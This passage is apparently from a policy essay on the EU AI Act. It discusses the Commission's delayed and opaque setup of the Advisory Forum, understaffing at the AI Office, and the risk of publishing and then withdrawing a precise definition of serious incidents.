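The Commission was slow to consult, too. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum through which companies and civil society can advise on its application. In April 2026, nine months after the guidelines on general-purpose models came out, dozens of groups were still protesting, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, about the forum's late and opaque creation. Understaffing may make an authority both late and poorly informed. If so, more staff would help with both problems and reduce the trade-off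 between acting quickly and being well informed.

A hasty answer does less harm when it is easy to change, and the AI Office can amend its guidelines on serious incidents without new legislation. But Fuller himself warned that "a specious clarity can be more damaging than an honest open-ended vagueness". If the Commission published a precise definition and withdrew it a year later, developers who had rebuilt their reporting around it would have reason to doubt the next one.
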